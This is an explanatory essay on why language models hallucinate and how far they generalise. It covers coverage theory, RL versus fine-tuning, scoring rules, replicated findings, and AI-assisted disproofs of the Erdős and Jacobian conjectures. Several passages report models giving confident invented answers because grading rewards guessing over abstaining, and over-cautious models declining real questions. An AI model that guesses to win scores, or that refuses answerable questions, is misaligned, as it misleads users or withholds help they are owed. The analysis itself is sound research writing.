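Gemini 3.6 Flash usually identified nonexistent terms when asked directly whether they existed, but it still gave meanings for many of them. Jung and Gonen think this happens because the question implies that the thing is real. Next-token training would also lead us to expect this, because people seldom ask in ordinary text where something was discovered unless it exists, so the usual answer is a place.

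The questions about meaning probably overstate the problem. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could guess that the phrase means a skin reaction to the drug. A model should be able to work out a new phrase from known parts. Such an answer is scored as a pass if the model presents it as a guess, and as a fail if the model presents it as an established meaning. A model can't work out a date or a place this way, so the 14.1% and 27.1% for Gemini are stronger evidence of invention.

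Larger models were not always more reliable. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate mostly fell as size rose to 14 billion weights, then increased at 32 billion. The models with the lowest rates also tended to decline more questions about common, real concepts, so their low rates may partly reflect a general tendency to decline. Responses that declined to answer could still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as passes and found false information about related subjects in 11.

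Models that often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline for rare real ones. The correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common real concepts. A web search flagged 4.6% of the invented concepts the researchers checked as possibly real, but removing these didn't change the findings. The models had no access to web search during the tests, although Jung and Gonen say it often helps models recognise that a concept doesn't exist.

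### Producing an answer and checking one

A model may fail to produce a fact but still recognise it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. It then compared each model's ability to name the cure with its ability to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

Every model got better at checking answers before it got better at producing them. At some points, a model could judge proposed cures well but almost never name the right one. This gap didn't show in the training loss, which fell smoothly throughout. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Checking needs less information because the model only has to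 choose between yes and no, whereas naming the cure requires picking the right string of tokens from a vast number of alternatives.

The pattern is similar for real facts. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, for the scores of old basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose Alice remembers a score correctly, Bob misremembers it, and each asks the model to check. If its two judgements are independent, it will agree with only Alice 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob 2.4%, both about 10%, and neither 17.6%.

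A model that states a wrong score might therefore reject the same score if asked about it separately. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, and a model may be less able to reject its own mistakes because they are the answers it already rated most plausible.

Checking also goes wrong when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both as correct. The training text had made the new answer more probable but contained no statement that the old one was wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made similar mistakes about the American music charts. They rejected a random top-ten song more often than one that had held the position in question a week earlier or later.

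## What does training after pretraining change?

Checking an answer often takes less information than producing one, and much of post-training relies on this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, a program checks the final results, and training makes the answers that passed more probable. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group:

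advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. The possible gains from this training therefore depend on how much probability the pretrained model assigns to good answers.

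### Response coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study that probability, which I'll call response coverage. It is a property of the model, whereas training coverage is a property of the data: whether the data contains the parts, positions and combinations that a test needs. For a budget of N tries, they measure the share of responses in the data distribution for which

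(true probability of the response) / (model's probability of the response) ≥ N.

A smaller share is better, because the model is likely to miss these responses in N tries. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that this method works if and only if the share is small.

Cross-entropy loss can be a poor guide to this. Suppose every question has one good answer. Model A gives that answer a 5% probability on every question. Model B gives it 100% on nine questions out of ten, but one in a billion on the tenth.

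| | Average loss | Solved in 1 try | Solved within 8 tries | Solved within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.00 | 5% | 34% | 99.4% |
| Model B | 2.07 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better on one try, but more tries don't help it with the questions it gets wrong. Correct answers to those questions would also almost never come up during reinforcement learning, so there would be almost nothing to reward. Response coverage depends on how many of the model's misses are extreme, which the loss doesn't show because it averages their size.

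Long answers make the loss even less informative, because an answer's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. When Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs, the divergence between data and model grew in proportion to answer length, while response coverage stayed about the same. During training, the divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse.

Next-token training still tends to leave some probability on good answers, because its logarithmic loss heavily penalises giving a response far too little probability. If a model gives 5% of its training responses less than a thousandth of their true probability, its average loss per response rises by at least 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35. The model could offset this only by giving other training responses more than their true probability. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data these gains are too small to make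 up the difference, so the best-fitting model underestimates few responses this severely.

Rare responses show why this can work even when the divergence is very large. Suppose one response in 10,000 is of a certain kind, and 5,000 training examples happen to include none. A model that matches the counts gives that kind a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.01% of responses.

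The guarantee holds only relative to the training data. If the corpus contains no good answers to some kind of question, a model that matches it closely can still cover good answers poorly. The main theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. In a simplified linear model, ordinary gradient descent covered long responses less well, and rescaling the gradients fixed this.

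Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so researchers need a proxy for them. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### Do rewards for final answers teach new combinations?

Researchers also use pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. If the original model solves as many problems as the trained one when both get many tries, the training has mostly raised the probability of answers the original model could already produce.

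That is what Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found with two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on chosen examples, with reinforcement learning that followed a supervised warm-up. The tests used unseen combinations of known parts. Here are the results for SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training:

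| Training | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Reward for an exact answer | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Reward with partial credit for parts and structure | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

In the best case, reinforcement learning doubled accuracy when the model had one try, but the advantage almost disappeared when it had ten. A test on database queries showed the same pattern. On two of the benchmarks, the supervised models' wrong answers contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training data. So rewards seem to have made the model favour correct answers over wrong ones that looked familiar.

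Choosing better among methods a model has already learned can still produce a large improvement. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles. One version worked forwards from the start, another worked backwards from the result, and a third used either method at random. Each method suited one of two types of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the versions trained on one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy, while the version trained on both reached at least 95% by matching the method to the puzzle. No version developed a method that was missing from its earlier training.

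Other experiments have found effects beyond re-ranking. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models single functions, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to apply one function to the output of another. The models also used this ability in new settings.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) report a similar result with invented biographies. Their questions required a model to combine facts stored in its weights with facts given in the prompt. They fine-tuned one model directly on such questions, and it scored 90% on familiar chains of relations but 18% when a chain included a relation it had never been asked about. They taught another model to use each kind of fact separately. Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then nearly doubled that model's scores, and it still did much better than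 before reinforcement learning even when allowed 512 tries per question. For the model trained on combined questions from the start, the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared by about 32 tries.

I don't think the gap at 512 tries settles whether the combination was new. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up within 512 tries only 5% of the time, so the test can't distinguish an answer the model rarely gives from one it never gives. The model with the two separate skills also answered 24% to 35% of the joint questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

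Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what happens without those successes. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applying them in that order turns 41728 into 17284 and then 47284. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, and some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. All then had the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only if every step was correct:

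| Examples of mixed sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The figures are one-try accuracy on new sequences before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, none of the models without mixed examples solved any test problem in 64 tries. Gemma improved anyway. The training logs show that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and these few chance successes were apparently enough for it to start improving.

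Qu's results also complicate the claim that a model must master each skill separately first. Some versions saw the adding operation only inside 300 mixed sequences and could hardly ever perform it alone. Reinforcement learning still raised their accuracy on mixed sequences from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Whether the model sometimes produced a complete solution mattered most.

Rewarding intermediate steps can help when a model rarely solves a problem. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on one competition problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, and giving credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. The researchers had to know the solution to choose those five results, and they tested only that problem,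 so the model may not have learned anything it could use on other problems.

On harder problems, reinforcement learning seems to add some solutions and lose others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,024 tries at each of 60 competition mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 27 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 23 of the 30 from 2025. Afterwards, it solved 25 from each year. One problem went from no correct answers to 24. On 377 programming problems, a version trained on mathematics and code solved 12 that the base model had missed, but failed on 22 that the base model had solved.

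### Which tasks to reward

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that training models on single skills, which are easier to check than long solutions, does little to help them combine those skills later. They trained models to update data structures, such as lists and search trees, using either one operation per problem or a sequence of operations. Practice on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while practice on sequences improved both.

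Part of the reason is that small error rates compound over a long sequence. Training on single operations may also leave out situations that arise partway through a sequence, such as switching from inserting to deleting. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly found that adding missing skills back as isolated examples helped little with deeper combinations, whereas adding them back in combinations did help.

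Training on combined problems can improve a model's accuracy on longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. On chains of three problems, models with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy when trained on these pairs and 40% when trained on the original problems. With 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

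The benefit shrinks when a task needs a skill that the practice didn't include. He and colleagues found that their sequence-trained model improved only modestly on trees with several dimensions and on stories about clinic appointments that it had to translate into tree operations. Response coverage would lead us to expect this, because a model that can't perform a necessary step will seldom produce a complete solution for training to reward.

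### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers supplied in the training examples, so the model doesn't have to produce a good answer first. When those answers contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining, this can train it to make facts up.

Suppose a base model has no information about certain people's birthdays. When asked, it says "I don't know" 40% of the time and otherwise gives a random date. A fine-tuning example supplies the true date, to which the model had given a probability of 0.6/365. The loss on the example is

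ln(1/0.6) + ln 365 = 0.51 + 5.90 = 6.41.

The model can remove the 0.51 by always giving a date, which helps with every such example and carries over to people outside the fine-tuning data. To remove the 5.90, it has to memorise each birthday separately, which doesn't help with anyone else's. A thousand of these examples can therefore teach at most a thousand birthdays, along with a general habit of answering.

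This fits the trivia experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which the model made up answers unless its fine-tuning had included examples of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. My example explains the later increase but not the early reduction, which might come from the model getting better at using facts it already has.

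To avoid this problem, developers need to know which facts the model hasn't already learned. These differ between models, so a correct answer written by an expert may reinforce a fact that one model has learned but train another model to guess.

### How rewards can damage calibration

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer is right, but a model rewarded for correct answers earns the most by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. The model minimises the loss by giving A a probability of 60% and B 40%. But if it earns 1 point for each correct answer, it does best by always choosing A.

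In practice, training usually also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Clay and colleagues write the objective as the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(average reward / c).

With c at 0.1, A gets 0.6 × e⁶ and B gets 0.4 × e⁴. After rescaling, A's probability is 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. The model now samples correct answers 58% of the time instead of 52%, so its score is better but its calibration is much worse. This is one way to explain why GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning.

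Training can make a model more certain without teaching it anything useful. Clay and colleagues gave OLMo 3, an open model, random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. The uncertainty in its token probabilities fell slightly, while its accuracy on school-level word problems dropped from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards can, by chance, reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, correct or not.

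### Scoring rules that make "I don't know" worthwhile

The grading of answers also affects whether guessing pays. Suppose a model has probability p of being right, a correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer also earns nothing, the expected score from answering is p, so even a one-in-a-thousand guess is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score is

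p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only when p is greater than 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than it would give an answer with a few false statements. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to favour guessing, even if a separate hallucination test discourages it.

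Suppose a model would be 95% sure of its answers to 60 questions and 20% sure of its answers to another 40, and its confidence is accurate. The table compares three ways of using it. In the last, the model relies on a less accurate warning signal, which catches 80% of its wrong answers but also stops 20% of its right ones:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
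|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Decline below 75% confidence | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |
| Decline on the less accurate signal | 52 | 7 | 41 | 52 | 31 |

When the model's confidence is accurate, abstaining prevents 32 wrong answers and loses eight correct ones. With the less accurate signal, it prevents only 28 wrong answers and loses 13 correct ones. Reinforcement learning can damage calibration, so a model's confidence may already be less accurate when abstention training begins.

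Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that one model can answer more or less cautiously as required. Researchers could then check whether the model's errors fall as the threshold rises. The paper argues for such grading but doesn't train a model with it, so it doesn't measure how many answers would be lost. Jung and Gonen found that the more cautious models also declined more questions about real things, which suggests that making a model more cautious can lose answers. But they compared different models, so their finding can't show how a penalty would change a single model.

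A penalty may also fail to teach abstention to a model that rarely abstains, for the same reason that rewards failed to teach Qu's models to combine operations. If all eight sampled answers are wrong guesses, they all score −3, so training has no better answer to reinforce. If the model says "I don't know" 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will include that answer. I expect supervised examples of abstention to be a useful first step, provided they cover the questions this model can't answer.

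### What retrieval and tools change

A model can also look up an answer instead of declining to give one. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt, and tools such as search engines and calculators add their results, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the fact. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination.

A model can fail to use a fact even when it is in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues examined questions that one of their models got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. Before that training, 86% of its first mistakes came at a step that required a fact from the prompt, although the model had practised reading such facts. Afterwards, only 30% did, and most of the others involved facts it had to recall from its weights.

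Models also need training to use several tools. In a small test by He and colleagues, a model trained on requests that needed one function call did not do well on those that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both.

A search tool helps only if the model uses it when it lacks a fact. The internal signal that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper Andrej Karpathy didn't write could also prevent a search, because the model would treat a familiar name as a known fact. If the model searches and finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess. Search also wouldn't help much with counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A line of code would, but only if the model runs it before answering.

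## How far beyond their training data do the models of late 2026 get?

Newer models have replaced many of the ones whose failures are described in earlier sections. GPT-4 garbled rare ciphers in 2023, and o1-preview dates from 2024. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

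### Fifty findings, run again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly findings about language models go out of date. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They gave each finding a relative effect size, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. They then fitted a trend line by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

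One of the 50 findings comes from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. If the effect is defined as that percentage, the finding no longer holds once the trend line falls to 11%.

By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired and 17 (34%) had weakened. Another eight (16%) persisted and three (6%) had grown stronger. Here are the ones closest to the subject of generalisation and hallucination:

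| Status in September 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | Miscounting letters; errors in arithmetic with unusual number bases; missing facts in the middle of a long prompt; inventing citations |
| Weakened | The reversal curse; failures on two-hop questions; invented software packages; hallucinations in niche subjects |
| Strengthened | Favouring some numbers when asked for a random one |

Counting letters and adding in another base both follow rules. In base nine, 45 + 34 is 80, because 5 + 4 makes one full nine to carry. An older model could answer 79, the familiar base-ten sum, much as GPT-4 decoded rare ciphers into likely but wrong sentences. A model that writes out the carrying needs only small steps that it has practised many times.

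Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations, though some other models still do. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on their work, puts the rate for the best current models at or close to zero. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's lower bound, which does not make these errors unavoidable. No rule generates the titles of real papers, so learning a general rule can't explain the decline. The models may have learned more references or become more careful about which ones they give, but we can't tell which from these rates.

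Software packages are harder because their names follow conventions, so a model can compose a convincing name for a package that nobody has written. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a program loads by name, and the model can avoid the error only by knowing which names exist. Niche subjects have the same difficulty because few documents cover them. The reversal curse and two-hop failures arise because training stores a fact in a form that works for some questions but not others. Queen and Zou class both as structural limits.

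The result on random numbers is the opposite. Rewards for correct answers push a model towards its single most likely answer, which could also make it choose the same number more often. This explanation is a guess, because Queen and Zou measured the change but not its cause.

A finding can count as "expired" while the effect is still strong in some models, because the trend line covers the whole panel. The repeated experiments also keep their original difficulty, so they could miss an effect that appears only on harder tasks. For example, o1-preview did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. A model that now adds short numbers in base nine correctly might still make mistakes with long ones.

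The choice of findings matters too. Developers have good reason to fix a widely cited failure, and the published test questions may have ended up in later training data, so obscure failures may last longer. The counts are also small. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, so reclassifying one would change that share by 11 percentage points.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Hallucinations about niche facts have a benchmark of their own. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. The company, which compares AI models, reports three measures:

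accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were slightly above zero. The current version, v1.1, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

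Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Wrong answers and declined questions together made up 21%, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. (Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%.) When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate looks worse than it is because it leaves out the questions the model got right. A model that got 20% of the questions right, answered 40% wrongly and declined the rest would have a hallucination rate of 50%. That is lower than Fable 5.2's, but it would give users more than three times as many false answers.

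The net score also leaves room for guessing, because answering pays whenever the model is more than 50% sure. At exactly 50% it makes no difference to the expected score. Imagine 100 questions on which a model is certain of 67 answers, has an even chance on 24 and has no idea about nine:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the 24 uncertain questions | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
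| Decline them | 67 | 0 | 33 | 67 | 0% |

The top row reproduces Fable 5.2's results. The real model's confidence surely doesn't divide so neatly, but the example shows that hallucination rates can differ greatly even when knowledge and net score are the same. Most benchmarks reward guessing even more.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It must also have known less than Fable 5.2, or at least have given fewer right answers. With a rate of 4%, a model that gets a share A of the questions right has a net score of

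100 × (A − 0.04 × (1 − A)).

Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy can't have been above about 66%, because it wasn't among the top three models, the lowest of which scored 64. With an accuracy of 79% it would have scored 78, well above Fable 5.2's 67.

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, with a tiny fraction of the weights of the leading systems. A small model can't store many obscure facts, yet this one usually declined when it didn't have the answer. Recalling more facts and abstaining well are separate abilities, as the benchmark's first results also suggested. In 2025 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second and third for accuracy, but their hallucination rates were more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. A low rate doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, since one that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero.

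Contamination doesn't seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models tested in October 2026, the average net score on the public questions was 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. If developers had trained on the published questions, the public score would have been higher than the private one.

### Two conjectures that AI helped to overturn

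Trivia questions test what a model has stored. In 2026, models also produced mathematics that nobody had written down before, so we can ask what they built it from.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points on a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, since each inner point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. A finer grid, scaled so that √65 grid steps equal one unit, gives about 8n pairs. Each inner point then has 16 others one unit away, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than grids like these.

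An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. According to *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem. *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想* (Nan Boyi, 2026), a Chinese news report, identifies the branch as algebraic number theory. Erdős's own grids already relied on simple number theory, through the sums of two squares, but the model's version of the connection was new. Within days, mathematicians had used related techniques on other important problems, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result.

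The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which such a map stretches or shrinks small volumes around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two inputs that are close enough together have different outputs. The conjecture held that when the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map can be undone everywhere, so that no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are.

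In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that this is false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from the post and explains that he used Claude Fable 5. His counterexample is

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The determinant is −2 at every point, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, for example, the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

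Finding the map is harder. Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which have to vanish. Three general polynomials of this degree in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

Tao then rebuilds the counterexample from familiar parts. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three such products, because any of its three factors can serve as the linear one. So three inputs share an output, as the counterexample requires. The map also has to keep nearby inputs apart, and Tao ensures this by fixing the resultant of the linear and quadratic polynomials at 1. The resultant is zero when the two polynomials share a root, so here they never do.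 A small change to the polynomials therefore can't swap the linear factor's root with one of the others, and among nearby inputs the product determines both polynomials.

The space of these inputs has too many dimensions, so the last step is to take a three-dimensional slice of it. Polynomial changes of variable turn a suitable slice into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao checks this by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

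Both results therefore look like new combinations of known parts. The evidence is better for the Jacobian counterexample because Tao's construction is explicit, but he worked it out after the map was known, so Fable may have found the map by a different route. People also contributed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checks the map with proof software, notes that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map.

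Soon after the discovery, Claude also made a confident error about it. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that the premise was wrong, because no counterexample existed and the problem was still open. Decades of text had correctly described the conjecture as open. The news was probably too recent for the model's training data, and the model could not have worked out through algebra that Alpöge had posted his result. Rejecting a question's premise is the right response to an invented term such as "entermolecule chemistry", but here it produced a false answer.

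Models also still get easy questions wrong occasionally. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding, because a model that gives the right answer 99.9% of the time has only a 90% chance of getting through 100 repetitions without a mistake.

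### What search and rewards contributed

The mathematical results came from systems that had been through much more than next-token prediction. Measuring exactly how much next-token prediction contributed would require giving the base model the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same help checking them. The available accounts allow only a rougher estimate.

The mathematical parts most likely come from next-token training. Textbooks and papers contain algebraic number theory and resultants, and a model has to learn how to use them to predict such text well. Ruis and colleagues found that, in much easier mathematics, documents that show a method influence a model's answers to many different problems.

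Persistence probably comes more from reinforcement learning. An abridged version of the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem ran to more than 75,000 words, according to Nan. Published proofs leave out most of the dead ends, so a model that only imitated them would have few examples of abandoning one approach after another and carrying on. Training that rewards a correct final answer can reinforce this behaviour when it leads to one. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier announcements about them, thinks the model succeeded because it kept pursuing approaches that human researchers would have judged a poor use of their time. He also stresses that people took part throughout.

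Most mathematicians had assumed Erdős was right and looked for a proof. According to OpenAI's researchers, the model tried many directions that seemed absurd. Searching this widely may have been an advantage, though the corpus from which the model learned number theory must also have contained the majority opinion.

Search can turn a small chance into a likely success if there is a way to recognise the right answer. Suppose each independent attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Then 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which a mathematician or a proof checker can pick out. The same method fails for an unknown birthday, because without a record of the birth there is no way to tell the right date from the other 364.

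Outsiders can't tell from the published successes how often such searches fail, because they would also need to know which problems the models attempted without success. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of further results, on subjects from coding theory to group theory. Quanta Magazine reports that these include solutions to three more of Erdős's problems.

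### Recombination or understanding?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether systems trained to predict text could do this kind of work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language it has observed, using information about how they combine but without reference to meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) made a similar argument with a thought experiment, in which an octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It can chat convincingly, but when an islander facing an angry bear asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

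Models still write fluent falsehoods, as this view predicts, and they still word a guess much like a known fact. The view also suggests that models should fail when a situation calls for more than familiar patterns of words, but this has mostly been wrong. Current models give workable advice about situations that no document describes, and they have produced new proofs that mathematicians have verified. McCoy and colleagues also found an orderly structure of words and roles inside several models, which is hard to call haphazard.

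However, Bender's central claim was about meaning, and success at mathematics doesn't settle whether a model's words refer to anything. Her octopus also learned from much less than current systems do. It saw only two people's messages, whereas many models now train on images as well as text and receive rewards that depend on whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, gives recombination a larger role. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at familiar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can acquire it with enough training data, and that the better test is how efficiently the system learns new tasks. He has since described language models as stores of reusable programs. In his view a model can retrieve and apply these programs, but it needs some form of search to assemble a new one. If he is right,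 larger models trained only on text should make little progress on unfamiliar puzzles.

That is roughly what happened on the first version of ARC. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with long reasoning at test time, after reinforcement learning and training that included some of the public puzzles. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks and suggested that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning. The mathematics of 2026 fits his account of how such models work, but it also shows that a result can come from recombination with search and still be one that specialists had missed for 80 years.

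Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced the text. His example is a detective novel that ends just as the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

This argument is persuasive for perfect prediction, but weaker for a model that is merely very good. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and five suspects, and a model that hasn't followed the plot gives each suspect a probability of 20%. Its loss on the culprit's name is ln 5, or 1.61, which adds only 0.000016 to the average loss per token. Almost all of the reward for better prediction comes from the other tokens. A model can therefore have an excellent loss without being able to solve the crime, although training on many novels gives some reward for learning how.

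If Sutskever is right, failures of understanding should diminish as prediction improves. The 39 findings in Queen and Zou's study that no longer hold or have weakened are consistent with this, but the newer models also had more reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to better prediction alone. The reversal curse persists, which is hard to reconcile with his view, because someone who understands that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also knows who her son is. Sutskever himself said in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he treated this as a central unsolved problem.

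On many tasks, people who think models recombine what they have learned and people who think models understand it now expect the same thing. Both should predict success if a model has learned the parts, can combine them in the right order and can check the result. They still disagree about problems that need a part nobody has invented. The Jacobian counterexample doesn't settle this disagreement, because Tao could rebuild it from polynomial multiplication and resultants, which mathematicians have used since at least the nineteenth century.
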